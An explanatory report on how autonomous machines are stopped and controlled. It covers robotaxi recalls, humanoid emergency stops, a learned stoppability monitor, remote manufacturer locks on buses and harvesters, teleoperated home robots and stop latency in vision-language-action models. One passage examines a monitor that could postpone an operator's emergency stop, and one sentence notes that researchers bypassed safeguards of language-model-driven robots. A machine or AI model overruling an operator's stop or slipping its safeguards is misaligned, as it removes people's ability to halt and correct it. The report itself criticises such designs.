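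The second recall concerns intersections where a person is directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the May 8, 2026 collision that led to it. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies is a minor outlet, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, gives the same outline. Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6.

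Here the car received and accepted the officer's stop signal, but the order lapsed when the officer dropped out of view. A human driver would assume that the order stood until the officer waved them on. The software needs the same rule, so a stop signal should stay in force until somebody with authority cancels it. However, the officer may walk away without cancelling it, and the car would then be stuck waiting and have to contact remote staff for instructions.

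Hogan asks who is giving the signals, since the person waving a car through a red light may not be a police officer. A human driver judges this from the uniform, the patrol car and the situation, and sometimes gets it wrong. Anyone could easily strand a car that obeyed every raised hand, but a car that demanded proof of authority would ignore a passer-by warning it about a hole in the road. A car could reasonably require little evidence to obey a signal to stop and much more to obey an order to break a traffic rule, since a needless stop usually does less harm.

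### What the safety record leaves out

Waymo usually answers criticism by citing its crash record. It claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company's figures deserve some caution, but independent reporting in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found from federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Its accidents in Los Angeles still tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road.

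The record is a good argument for letting the cars drive, but it doesn't resolve San Francisco's complaint, because crash statistics don't include delays such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late behind a stationary robotaxi. Measuring that harm would take data on how often the cars stop, where, and for how long. The city has asked for this data, but Waymo claims it is confidential. The city has the better case, since the cars stop on public streets and its fire crews have to work around them.

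The other dispute is over who may move a stuck car. Waymo's representatives agreed at the hearing that the city relies too much on first responders to move them, and the company says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles. There are good reasons to limit who can switch off the automation and drive the car away. Thieves could use the same method, a passenger may be inside, and a firefighter who misjudges whether the software has disengaged could be hurt.

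But under the procedure that San Francisco's firefighters describe, the company has to release the car first. On the night of the blackout, they had to request this through a hotline that was keeping callers on hold. Access that depends on a phone call is hardest to get when the most cars are stuck. A credential that works at the car itself, issued to fire crews in advance and logged at each use, would keep out most thieves without making an ambulance wait for someone to answer the phone.

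## Emergency stops for machines that cannot simply be switched off

Most factory machines have an emergency stop that removes power. A humanoid robot falls over without power, so people who build walking robots have to decide what the button should do instead. A fire crew can safely switch off a robotaxi once it has stopped, because a car stays upright without power.

### The three stop categories

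IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | How the machine stops | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and brakes or friction end the motion | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a halt, then power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a halt | On |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and the designer chooses between them after assessing the risks. Category 2 is for ordinary pauses, such as a robot waiting for its next part. It leaves the motors powered, so a software fault could restart them while somebody has an arm in the machine.

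Cutting the power suits a robot arm bolted to the floor. Its joints usually have spring-loaded brakes that electricity holds open, so they clamp when the power goes. The base can't tip, and the arm stays roughly where it was. For an arm moving a heavy load fast, a category 1 stop is often better because the motors can slow the load more gently than the brakes can.

### Why a humanoid needs a different stop

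A humanoid's feet can push on the floor but not pull on it, so the robot stays up only while its motors keep correcting its balance. Joint brakes wouldn't keep it upright, because a humanoid that locks every joint in mid-stride falls over. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* that a humanoid's emergency stop has to run a fallback controller that keeps the robot balanced while it comes to a halt.

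Cutting power to a walking robot can make it fall, and the fall can release more energy than the robot carried while walking. By a rough calculation, AgiBot's 35 kg X2 carries about 39 joules of kinetic energy at a walking speed of 1.5 m/s. If its legs go limp and its centre of mass drops half a metre, the fall releases about 170 joules, more than four times as much. Friction in the joints absorbs part of that, but a taller, heavier robot would release more energy in a fall.

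A robot that falls with its power on can be worse. Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, that lost its balance in front of a crowd in China. It thrashed on the ground and hit a man, apparently its operator, who had tried to catch it. Once it was down, cutting the power would have been the right response, as with the humanoid on the floor in Beijing.

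Engineers at a Chinese factory had an easier decision when a larger Unitree robot, the H1, began thrashing while hanging from a test frame. They switched it off before it could hurt anyone, according to heise online's *Malfunction*. The frame was there to hold the robot up, so they could cut the power without it falling.

The best stop therefore depends on the robot's posture and surroundings. An upright humanoid with space around it should brake, sit or kneel, and then cut its own power (a category 1 stop). An upright robot that is crushing somebody's hand should perhaps go limp instead, if the fall would do less harm, but its software may not recognise the situation.

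### How far the robot travels first

Suppose a robot is walking at 1.5 m/s when somebody steps into its path. The operator takes 1 s to notice and press the button, and the signal takes another 0.2 s to have an effect. The robot then brakes at 1 m/s². For speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the total distance is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

The robot travels 1.8 m before it starts to slow down and another 1.1 m while braking, about 2.9 m in total. It stops 2.7 s after the person appears.

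| Situation | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.8 m | 1.1 m | 2.9 m |
| Half the delay | 0.9 m | 1.1 m | 2.0 m |
| Twice the deceleration | 1.8 m | 0.6 m | 2.4 m |
| Half the speed | 0.9 m | 0.3 m | 1.2 m |
| Running at 5 m/s | 6.0 m | 12.5 m | 18.5 m |

Having the robot walk more slowly helps most because it shortens both parts of the stopping distance. When the robot runs, a handheld stop button does little to protect people nearby, so running tests need barriers like the one a humanoid hit in Beijing.

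A deceleration of 1 m/s² is gentle compared with a car's, but a humanoid that brakes much harder may tip over its own toes. If its centre of mass is at height *h* and its foot can press on the floor a distance *x* ahead of that point, the most it can brake without tipping is roughly:

*a* = *g* × *x*/*h*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². If the robot's centre of mass is 70 cm above the floor and its toes are 7 cm ahead of it, the limit is about 1 m/s². Stepping to a point 20 cm ahead of the centre of mass raises the limit to 2.8 m/s², but the robot can do this only if one foot is free to move and the floor there is clear. Whether the robot falls when someone presses the stop button can therefore change within half a second.

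### Safe-stoppability

Sun and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, turned this problem into a definition. A state, *x*, describes the robot at one instant, including its posture and motion. The stoppability of that state is a probability:

*V*(*x*) = Pr(the robot reaches its final posture within the time limit and stays safe on the way, if the stop begins at *x*)

Staying safe means the robot doesn't fall, hit anything it shouldn't or exceed its joint limits. The final posture, its minimal risk condition, is a stable stand with both feet on the ground and both arms raised alongside the body.

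The designer then picks a threshold, *α*, and the safe-stoppable envelope is the set of all states where *V*(*x*) is at least *α*. If *α* is 0.95, a state from which the stop would work 97 times in 100 is inside the envelope, and one from which it would work 90 times in 100 is outside.

The envelope depends on the fallback controller as well as on the robot. If a humanoid has its hands under a shelf, a fallback that raises the arms at once will hit the shelf, while one that draws the hands back first may not. The second fallback has a larger envelope on the same robot.

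The researchers' choice of final posture may also conflict with IEC 60204-1. A humanoid generally needs powered joints to stand, so a stop that leaves it standing looks like category 2, which the standard doesn't allow for emergencies. Having the robot sit down before cutting the power would make the stop category 1, but the extra movement would give the robot more chances to hit something.

### How the monitor learns

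Sun and colleagues trained a neural network, which they call a monitor, to estimate *V*(*x*) from simulated stops. Nobody can calculate *V*(*x*) exactly for a machine with this many joints, and trying thousands of bad stops on a real robot would wreck it.

1. The robot performs its normal task while the researchers record its states.
2. They put a simulated copy of the robot into one of those states and trigger the fallback controller.
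3. They label the state safe if the copy reaches the final posture without a fall or collision, and unsafe otherwise.
4. The network trains on many labelled states until it can estimate the chance of a safe stop from a state it hasn't seen.
5. The researchers find where its errors are largest, sample those parts of new runs more densely, and train it again.

The fifth step saves effort because most states are easy to classify. In simulation, the method correctly identified 87.9% of unsafe states after training on 7,339 examples. A network trained on about the same number of evenly spaced examples identified 78.3%, and one trained on 12,564 evenly spaced examples identified 89.2%.

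Sun and colleagues suggest that the monitor could discourage a stop at a bad moment, or trigger the fallback itself before the robot reaches a state from which it can't stop safely. They leave connecting the monitor to the robot's switching logic for future work.

Using the monitor to discourage a stop is more troubling. If the monitor can delay an operator's emergency stop until the robot is in a better posture, it becomes a protective function that overrules the operator, and a wrong estimate could delay a stop that somebody urgently needs. It would be safer to let the monitor choose which fallback to run but not postpone it.

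An automatic stop may be triggered too late. By the time the monitor correctly judges that a stop would fail, the robot is already outside the envelope, and a stop triggered then will probably fail. Setting a high threshold for the predicted chance of success gives some warning if that chance declines gradually. In the researchers' task, though, the same state nearly always led to the same result, which suggests that the envelope has a sharp edge. If so, the monitor would also need to predict where the robot is heading.

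### What the G1 tests found

The researchers had a G1 pick up an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and put it down. An augmented-reality headset projected a virtual environment onto the scene, so the robot could collide with simulated equipment without hitting anything real.

About 35% of the states sampled evenly from the recorded runs were unsafe, so in simulation, pressing the stop button at a random moment would have caused a fall or collision about a third of the time. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. Typically, the legs stayed still and the upper body hit something during the stop, because the fallback controller moved to its final posture without information about its surroundings. For this task, a fallback that withdrew the hands back along the path they took in might help more than a monitor.

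On five runs excluded from the training data, the monitor correctly classified 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. The robot was real but the stops were simulated, so these figures measure how often the monitor's classifications match the simulator's results. If the simulator models a G1's falls incorrectly, the monitor will reproduce those errors.

If 350 of 1,000 states are unsafe, a monitor with those scores would catch 329 of them and miss 21. It would also raise a false alarm for 195 of the 650 safe states, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. A factory could tolerate that if the alarm only slowed the robot down, but would struggle to if every alarm stopped the line.

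The hardware runs are weaker evidence for the sampling method than the simulations. A network trained on evenly spaced states from the same number of runs scored 93.3% on unsafe states and 77.3% on safe ones. The targeted method used 40% fewer examples and did slightly better on unsafe states but clearly worse on safe ones. Sun and colleagues present this as desirable caution, which is fair for a safety device, but simply moving a monitor's threshold can also make it more cautious.

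The monitor also did worse on floors with more grip than any it had trained on. In a separate simulation test, it identified only 74.7% of unsafe states on these floors, compared with 88.8% under normal conditions. Feet that would have slipped slightly now gripped, and the robot's forward momentum tipped it over them. The monitor's score on safe states hardly changed, falling from 91.9% to 91.5%, so operators wouldn't have seen a rise in false alarms to warn them of the problem. A company that moved its robot from polished concrete to rubber matting would need to test the monitor again.

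### The claim to Safety Integrity Level 2

Sun and colleagues adjusted the threshold so that the monitor identified 99.38% of unsafe states in simulation, but it then identified only 62.05% of safe states. They argue that reliability above 99% satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of Safety Integrity Level 2 (SIL 2).

The level comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. It has four levels, each with two scales. One scale is for functions needed no more than once a year, such as operating an emergency valve in a chemical plant, and the other is for functions needed more often or all the time.

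| Level | Needed once a year or less: chance of dangerous failure each time | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |

The second scale applies to the G1 because the robot is most at risk when it picks things up and puts them down, and it does both on every trip. The claim is presumably based on the first scale, where a miss rate of 0.62% is within the SIL 2 range. On the second scale, if the robot relied on the monitor once an hour and each miss was dangerous, it would have 0.0062 dangerous failures an hour, which is 6,200 times the SIL 2 limit.

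The level also applies to the complete safety function, from the sensors through the computer and fallback controller to the motors. IEC 61508 has further requirements for how engineers design hardware and develop software, which no accuracy score can meet. On the five hardware runs, the monitor missed 5.9% of unsafe states, which would be SIL 1 even on the more lenient scale.

The SIL 2 claim is not justified, and more testing is unlikely to change that. To show with 95% confidence that a robot has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, testers would need about 3 million hours without one. That would take 340 years with one robot running non-stop, or four months with a thousand. The monitor is still a promising way to find where a stop fails and improve the fallback controller, a use Sun and colleagues also propose.

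### The controller kicked out of the operator's hand

Even a perfect fallback controller needs someone to trigger it. On September 7, 2026, a humanoid robot in Shaoxing, China, kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand. He had started its program a few seconds earlier, according to adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026). He dodged another movement, picked up the remote and moved away, and the robot ended with what looked like a martial arts bow. Khaama Press, relaying Fox News, reported no injuries.

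The reports disagree about much of the rest. Khaama Press describes a public demonstration, while HuffPost Greece places the incident in a laboratory, identifies the robot as a Unitree and says it knocked away the man's phone. *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, reports that the developers blamed faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor, but Khaama Press says they had not announced a cause.

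adn Noticias rightly points out that the footage doesn't show any intention to attack the operator, though some viewers saw the kick that way. The robot bowed afterwards, so it was probably playing a stored martial arts routine while the operator stood too close. It may have been facing him because of a sensor fault, or because someone started it while it faced the wrong way.

A stop button would not have prevented the first kick, because a foot moving at 5 m/s crosses a metre in 0.2 s, faster than most people can react. Distance was the only real protection. The operator was holding the control within the robot's reach, so he lost his means of stopping the next kick.

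Handheld controls for industrial robots often include an old remedy for this, an enabling switch that the operator must keep half pressed. The robot stops if the operator lets go or squeezes too hard in fright. With such a switch, kicking the control away would have stopped the robot. The drawback is that the robot also stops whenever the operator's grip slips, which is tolerable if it sits down but much less so if it collapses. A second person with another stop control, standing well back, would also have helped, both here and at Haidilao, where the employee with the app was also holding the robot.

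### The stop button at Davis station

A person may also fail to press a stop button within easy reach. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator and got caught in the steps, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

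Few machines are easier to stop than an escalator. As Perez notes, the danger is plain, and pressing the button takes no expertise or permission. One case can't show how often people fail to act, and Perez cites a study of security footage that found at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The two riders who pulled at McCluskey were evidently willing to help, but they may not have noticed the button or thought to free him by stopping the escalator.

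A customer can't easily tell whether a humanoid dancing in a shop is performing or malfunctioning, and doesn't know whether the stop button will make it freeze, sit or fall on them. If the button is on the robot's back, they have to come within reach of its arms to press it. A button on the wall avoids this but depends on a radio link. The shop's staff are the best people to stop the robot, provided they have practised doing so while it is moving.

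Perez also describes the opposite failure, in which somebody stops an escalator for no good reason and the sudden halt injures the riders. A child who pressed the stop button on a humanoid that goes limp could bring it down on themselves. What the robot does when stopped therefore affects how many people can safely have access to the button. If it reliably sits down, the button can be large, red and in plain view. A robot that collapses needs some guard against accidental presses, like the confirmation step in the X2's app.

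Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that in about 80% of them the system was not stopped. Where the harm was physical and a stop was possible but did not happen, mostly the technical means to stop the system were missing. Two language models coded the incidents, so the proportions are approximate, but they suggest that Davis station, with its working and clearly marked button, is not typical.

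### Standards for robots that balance

ISO, the international standards body, has been drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for machines with this problem. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots on legs or wheels that need continual correction to stay upright. The standard was still a draft in 2025, and ISO standards commonly take about three years to write. A draft can change before publication, so buyers should be cautious about any claim that a humanoid complies with it and check the standard's stage in ISO's catalogue.

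Manufacturers can meanwhile draw on older standards for industrial robots (ISO 10218), driverless industrial trucks (ISO 3691-4) and personal care robots (ISO 13482). These contain useful rules on speed, collisions and stopping, but mostly for machines that stay upright when the power goes off. A driverless truck that meets its standard can stop abruptly, and the worst result is usually a blocked aisle.

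*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety. Fewer dealt with standards, and researchers' use of the key existing standards lagged behind the technology.

The hardest decision in drafting ISO 25785-1 may be whether a humanoid that is still standing under its own power has completed an emergency stop. Counting it as stopped would suit fallback controllers like the G1's, but anyone who then reached in to free a trapped hand would be relying on the balance software to keep the robot still. A reasonable compromise would let the robot use power only while it lowers itself to the ground, with a separate timer that cuts the power after a few seconds even if it hasn't finished.

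## Manufacturers, states and intruders with access to the machine

Only someone near a machine can press its emergency stop, but a machine with a mobile connection can also take commands from people in another country, including some its owner never chose. Its manufacturer can rewrite its software or lock it, a government can order the manufacturer to do either, and an intruder with a stolen password may be able to do so too. In each case, the owner loses control even though the machine is working as designed.

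### How outsiders come to command a machine

Software updates are the most powerful form of access because they can change what every other command does. They can also remove limits, as when DJI dropped its no-fly zones.

A manufacturer may also be able to disable a machine directly. A lock that keeps a parked machine from starting is much safer than one that cuts power to a moving machine.

Some software works only while the customer pays. The US robot maker Boston Dynamics (2024) lets customers use Orbit, its fleet-management software, only during the subscription term. If a robot itself checks for a subscription before it moves, a missed payment can immobilise it. Buying the robot outright doesn't fully solve this, because the buyer may only license the software inside it, as with home robots under Neato Robotics' *End-User License Agreement* (2025).

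A government can order a manufacturer to use its access. It can also give orders through a channel that the law requires, as with California's restricted zones for robotaxis. Intruders with an employee's credentials need no legal power, because the machine accepts those credentials from anyone. Researchers have gained unauthorised control of commercial robots and bypassed the safeguards of robots driven by language models.

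### The Yutong buses in Norway

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, away from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Yutong could access the battery and power control system of its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. The cameras had no internet connection.

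The test showed that this access existed. Ruter says only that Yutong could "in theory" use it to stop the bus or make it inoperable, and doesn't report that anyone did so. Fortune (2025) went further, writing that the test had shown the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. Jalopnik's *Norway Discovers Its Chinese-Made Buses Can Be Remotely Turned Off* said the manufacturer could do this while a bus was moving, which Ruter's findings don't mention. It also said that nobody could drive the bus remotely.

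Reports also disagree about whether Yutong concealed the connection. Carscoops described the SIM cards as hidden, while electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) took Ruter's remark that the bus's systems were barely integrated as a sign that nobody had tried to hide a backdoor. But Ruter's point was that the bus is easy to isolate because a single connection leads to its critical functions. Yutong says the SIM cards are for updates and troubleshooting, and Carscoops reports that Ruter found no evidence of malicious activity.

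Yutong's access matters even if the company is honest, because anyone who took over its update system would gain the same access. Experts had already found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and Ruter says the platform's provider has dealt with them.

According to Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests*, Ruter is building firewalls that keep control local and can delay incoming signals, so that it can check updates before they take effect. These checks should catch an unexpected update, but a harmful change inside an expected one is much harder to find. The VDL bus avoids the problem because it can't receive wireless updates, but a mechanic has to visit every bus to fix a fault. At an hour per bus, a fleet of 300 would need 300 hours of work.

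Ruter wants to act before the next generation of buses arrives. It compares the functions of today's buses to those of a 2016 car and expects the risk to grow as buses get driver assistance and then autonomy. RSIS (2026), a Singapore think tank, wrote that Ruter had concluded the buses were a national security risk. Ruter puts it more cautiously in its own summary, writing that it found risks, informed the authorities and needs their help with national measures.

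### The farm machines from Melitopol

In spring 2022, Russian troops reportedly took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. They moved at least some of the machines about 1,100 km to Chechnya but couldn't start the harvesters there because someone had locked them remotely. The account comes from a CNN report that relied on one unnamed Ukrainian businessman.

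Accounts differ on who locked the machines. Farm Equipment names the dealership, Agrotek. Babel's *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya* names the owners, who may be the same people, since the machines came from the dealer's stock. Pig Business's headline, *John Deere vergrendelt door Russen gestolen landbouwmachines*, names John Deere itself.

Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose equipment was also stolen, commented on the dealer's Facebook posts that the machines had been locked remotely, according to Potato Grower's *Ukraine* (2022). The comment makes the general story more credible but doesn't confirm what happened to the John Deere harvesters in Chechnya. It is also unclear whether the lock held. According to Babel, the businessman had the impression that the thieves had found specialists in Russia to try to get round it.

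If the account is right, a remote lock was the only control the owners had left. Its effect depended on who held the key. If only the dealership had it, soldiers occupying the city could have forced its staff to unlock the machines. If John Deere had it, the soldiers couldn't have got to it, but a farmer whom the company had locked out by mistake couldn't have unlocked his own machine either.

### NEO and the people who can steer it

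NEO is a humanoid home robot from 1X, an American company. It is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through a chore it doesn't know (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). The expert wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through the robot's cameras.

1X has been open about having people control its NEO robot remotely. Joanna Stern tested NEO for The Wall Street Journal and watched it take two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly topple over while closing a dishwasher. She wrote that a person was controlling it, in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). Unitree also tells customers that most tasks will require remote control so that its robots can learn, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A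 Human Stranger*.

The company's published rules on consent are stricter than the arrangements for the buses:

- The owner schedules each session and then admits the expert by voice or phone, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. The experts are 1X employees in the United States.
- Each connection needs the owner's active consent, and the owner can end the session at any time, AiNews reports.
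- Rings of light on the robot's ears change colour while an expert is connected.
- The owner can mark rooms as off limits, and 1X promises to blur people in the video.

These measures have limits. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and that NEO can't clean a bathroom its owner has declared off limits. Owners may also feel some pressure to share more. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, presents privacy as a sliding scale, where sharing more data makes the robot better. He also acknowledged to The Jerusalem Post that there is always a risk of a security breach.

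The rules are promises by the company. To verify them, a laboratory would have to do what Ruter did and test whether the robot rejects a session that its owner hasn't approved. If the robot itself checks for approval, an employee can't get in without the owner, but if 1X's servers do, anyone who controls them can skip the check. Since NEO receives software updates, 1X could in principle change the check in either place. 1X's *NEO* also advertises that owners can pilot the robot themselves from anywhere in the world, so the owner's login needs protecting as well.

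People who let a company collect their data can't control everyone who later handles it. In 2020, according to SMARTmania, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed the homes of testers who had agreed to this. Contract workers in Venezuela then broke their contracts by sharing some of the pictures in closed online groups, including one of a woman on the toilet.

Police could ask for NEO's data too. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer interviewed in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), warned that a subpoena or search warrant might expose data a user thought was private. TechRadar also quotes a Reddit user who imagined police ordering an operator to search a house through the robot, which the user said would be illegal. Whether or not such an order would be legal, if the robot itself blocked operators who lacked the owner's consent,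 the authorities would first have to demand a software change, which is harder to do quickly or quietly.

### Manufacturer access against a local veto

Recalls are the best argument for manufacturer access. Xiaomi could fix the SU7's driver-assistance system with a software update. Garage visits would have taken months, and some owners would never have gone. A manufacturer that finds a dangerous fault in its humanoids can slow them all down the same day, even if their owners are asleep or abroad. Theft is another good reason, as is non-payment if the manufacturer still owns the robot. NEO subscribers must extend their plan or return the robot when the term ends, according to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*.

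The argument against this kind of access starts with the same speed and reach. Whoever can slow every humanoid in a day can also disable every bus in a city, whether through malice, a government order or a badly tested update. A transport company that can't refuse the command has no defence against it, and its passengers may have no stake in the dispute that caused it.

A local veto solves this only if it belongs to the right person. In Chechnya, the people standing next to the harvesters were the thieves, so a veto for whoever had the machine would have defeated the lock. An owner's veto over safety updates is also hard to defend when the risk falls on bystanders. The sensible answer is to set different rules for different commands. One possible scheme looks like this:

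| Command | Who has to approve it | If the connection is down |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, from beside the machine | Anyone | Still works |
| Brief remote stop of one machine | Operator or manufacturer | Fallback controller takes over |
| Lasting lock, or a stop of the whole fleet | Two separate parties | Present state continues |
| Ordinary update | Manufacturer and owner | Waits |
| Urgent safety update | Manufacturer and regulator | Waits, with reduced speed if necessary |
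| Remote control of the body | Owner, for each session | Session ends |

The brief remote stop should expire unless a second party confirms it. The manufacturer could then halt a dangerous robot at once, but could not keep the robot out of service on its own authority. A vehicle should respond to a remote stop by reaching a minimal risk condition rather than cutting power wherever it is.

### Signatures and shared keys

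A machine can use a digital signature to check who sent a command. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the command, and the machine checks the code with a matching public key. The command should also name the machine and carry a number that the sender never reuses, so that machines can reject a recorded command if someone sends it again. A valid signature proves which key was used, but someone may have stolen the key or forced its holder to sign.

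Requiring two keys makes theft and coercion harder, but it also makes a legitimate command easier to block. Suppose that a command needs any two of three keys, that a thief has a 1% chance of holding each key, that each legitimate holder is out of reach 5% of the time, and that these events are independent. The chance that the thief has at least two keys is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, where *p* is 0.01. The same formula with *p* at 0.05 gives the chance that too few holders are available.

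| Keys required | Thief can send the command | Rightful command is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| Both of two | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 |
| Any two of three | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 140 |

Requiring two of three keys is the best compromise. The owner, the manufacturer and an independent custodian could hold one key each. In Melitopol, the manufacturer and custodian could then have locked the machines even if soldiers had seized the dealer's key. But this protection fails if one event can compromise two keys. A government could order both a manufacturer and a custodian in its own country to sign, so a foreign buyer should want a custodian outside that country.

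### Working offline, keeping records and outliving the company

A lock command can't reach a machine once a thief has disconnected its antenna. A manufacturer can get round this by making the machine lock itself if it fails to check in regularly. This works like the heartbeat timer, but with an interval of days instead of tenths of a second. If a harvester must check in every seven days, a thief gets at most a week's use from it. But a farmer whose network is down for ten days loses at least three days of harvest. A longer interval, or a code the owner can enter by hand, would suit remote farms better. The emergency stop should always work without a connection.

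The machine should record every remote command, the key that signed it, the time, and whether the machine carried it out. This log would show who locked the harvesters, or whether an expert's visits to a home matched the sessions its owner approved. The owner and the manufacturer should each have a copy, because either may have a reason to alter it.

If the manufacturer closes, all of these protections can work against the owner. The machine gets no more security fixes, and if it needs permission from the company's server, it stops working when the server shuts down. A buyer of the company's assets might also acquire the keys. The documents that NEO's early customers accept leave this open. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) let the company transfer its rights freely but require customers to get its consent before transferring theirs. The full terms of sale come only at the time of purchase. 1X's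 *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the transfer of customers' personal information in a bankruptcy, but it covers data from the website and other dealings with the company, not control of the robot.

A manufacturer can prepare for this by leaving a final software release with the independent custodian, to be published if the company closes. The release removes the server checks and lets the owner approve updates from somebody else. Buyers should ask for it before they pay, because a bankrupt company has little reason to write it and may have no engineers left who can.

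## Learned controllers: commands that arrive late, are misread or are trained away

A manufacturer can usually make a conventional robot obey a new command by changing its code. This is harder with a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. The controller has to learn that "stop" means standing still, and it may learn this poorly or not at all, even if the robot's speech recognition is perfect.

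### The path of a spoken "stop"

Many research robots now use a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *VITA-E*, describe a system of this kind that runs on a Fourier GR2 humanoid. A command passes through three stages:

1. A vision-language model, similar to a chatbot that also accepts images, interprets the words and the scene.
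2. A learned motion policy combines the first model's output with the robot's joint positions and produces a short series of movements.
3. Joint controllers drive the motors to the positions in that series.

The vision-language model can pass "stop" to the motion policy like any other instruction, in which case the policy has to make the machine stop. Or it can recognise the word as a special case and cut off the motion policy.

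VITA-E runs two copies of the whole model, one controlling the robot while the other listens. If someone says "stop", the listening copy outputs a halt code that interrupts the first copy and sends the robot a halt command. This design needs more computing power than running a single copy.

Before training, the vision-language model responded correctly to none of the emergency stops in a test. The researchers then inserted "Stop!" at random points in recordings of tasks and trained the model to answer with the halt code, after which it responded correctly to all of them. The robot then stopped in all 30 trials, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

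A success rate also doesn't measure how far the arm moved before stopping. VITA-E's spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average, long enough for a hand moving at 0.5 m/s to travel more than a metre. A halt should be quicker because the model outputs the code first and the robot doesn't have to speak, but only a measured stopping time would confirm this.

The robot switched to a different task on command in 28 of 30 trials. In the other two, the model misclassified the new command as conversation, so the robot gave a spoken answer instead of switching. Successful switches are also delayed, because the robot first reverses its recent movements to return to its starting pose. This is a sensible precaution, but the arm could hit someone who has since reached into its earlier path.

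Spoken commands also take time to give, so *Premover* (Park, Jeong and Gong, 2026) lets a robot start moving before the person has finished the sentence, once a learned gate predicts that it has enough information. This cut the average time for a task from 60.5 to 49.7 seconds. Starting early suits "put the cup in the sink" better than "open the drawer, but not until I've moved my hand", where the important condition comes last.

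### Fifty actions at a time

Large models are too slow to compute each small movement separately, so they produce an action chunk, a list of movements that the robot carries out in order. While it works through the list, the robot doesn't take new information into account.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives figures for π0.5, a VLA from the US company Physical Intelligence. The robot needs a new action every 20 milliseconds, but the model takes 76 milliseconds to run, and the network adds another 10 to 20. The model therefore produces actions in chunks of 50, enough for one second of movement. Usually, the robot carries out the first 25, discards the rest and pauses while the model computes a new chunk.

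A command that arrives just after the model has read its inputs must wait for the next reading. The table shows the longest wait before a command can affect the robot's movement, and how far a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels in the meantime. The waits include an assumed 0.09 seconds of computing and network delay in the first two rows and 0.12 seconds in the third.

| Actions carried out per chunk | Longest wait | Distance travelled |
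|---|---|---|
| 50, then a pause | 1.18 s | 50 cm |
| 25, then a pause | 0.68 s | 25 cm |
| 6, with no pause | 0.24 s | 12 cm |

The last row uses Black and colleagues' real-time chunking method at its fastest possible setting. The model computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. The algorithm fixes the few actions that the robot will have completed before the new chunk is ready, and fills in the rest so that the movement continues smoothly.

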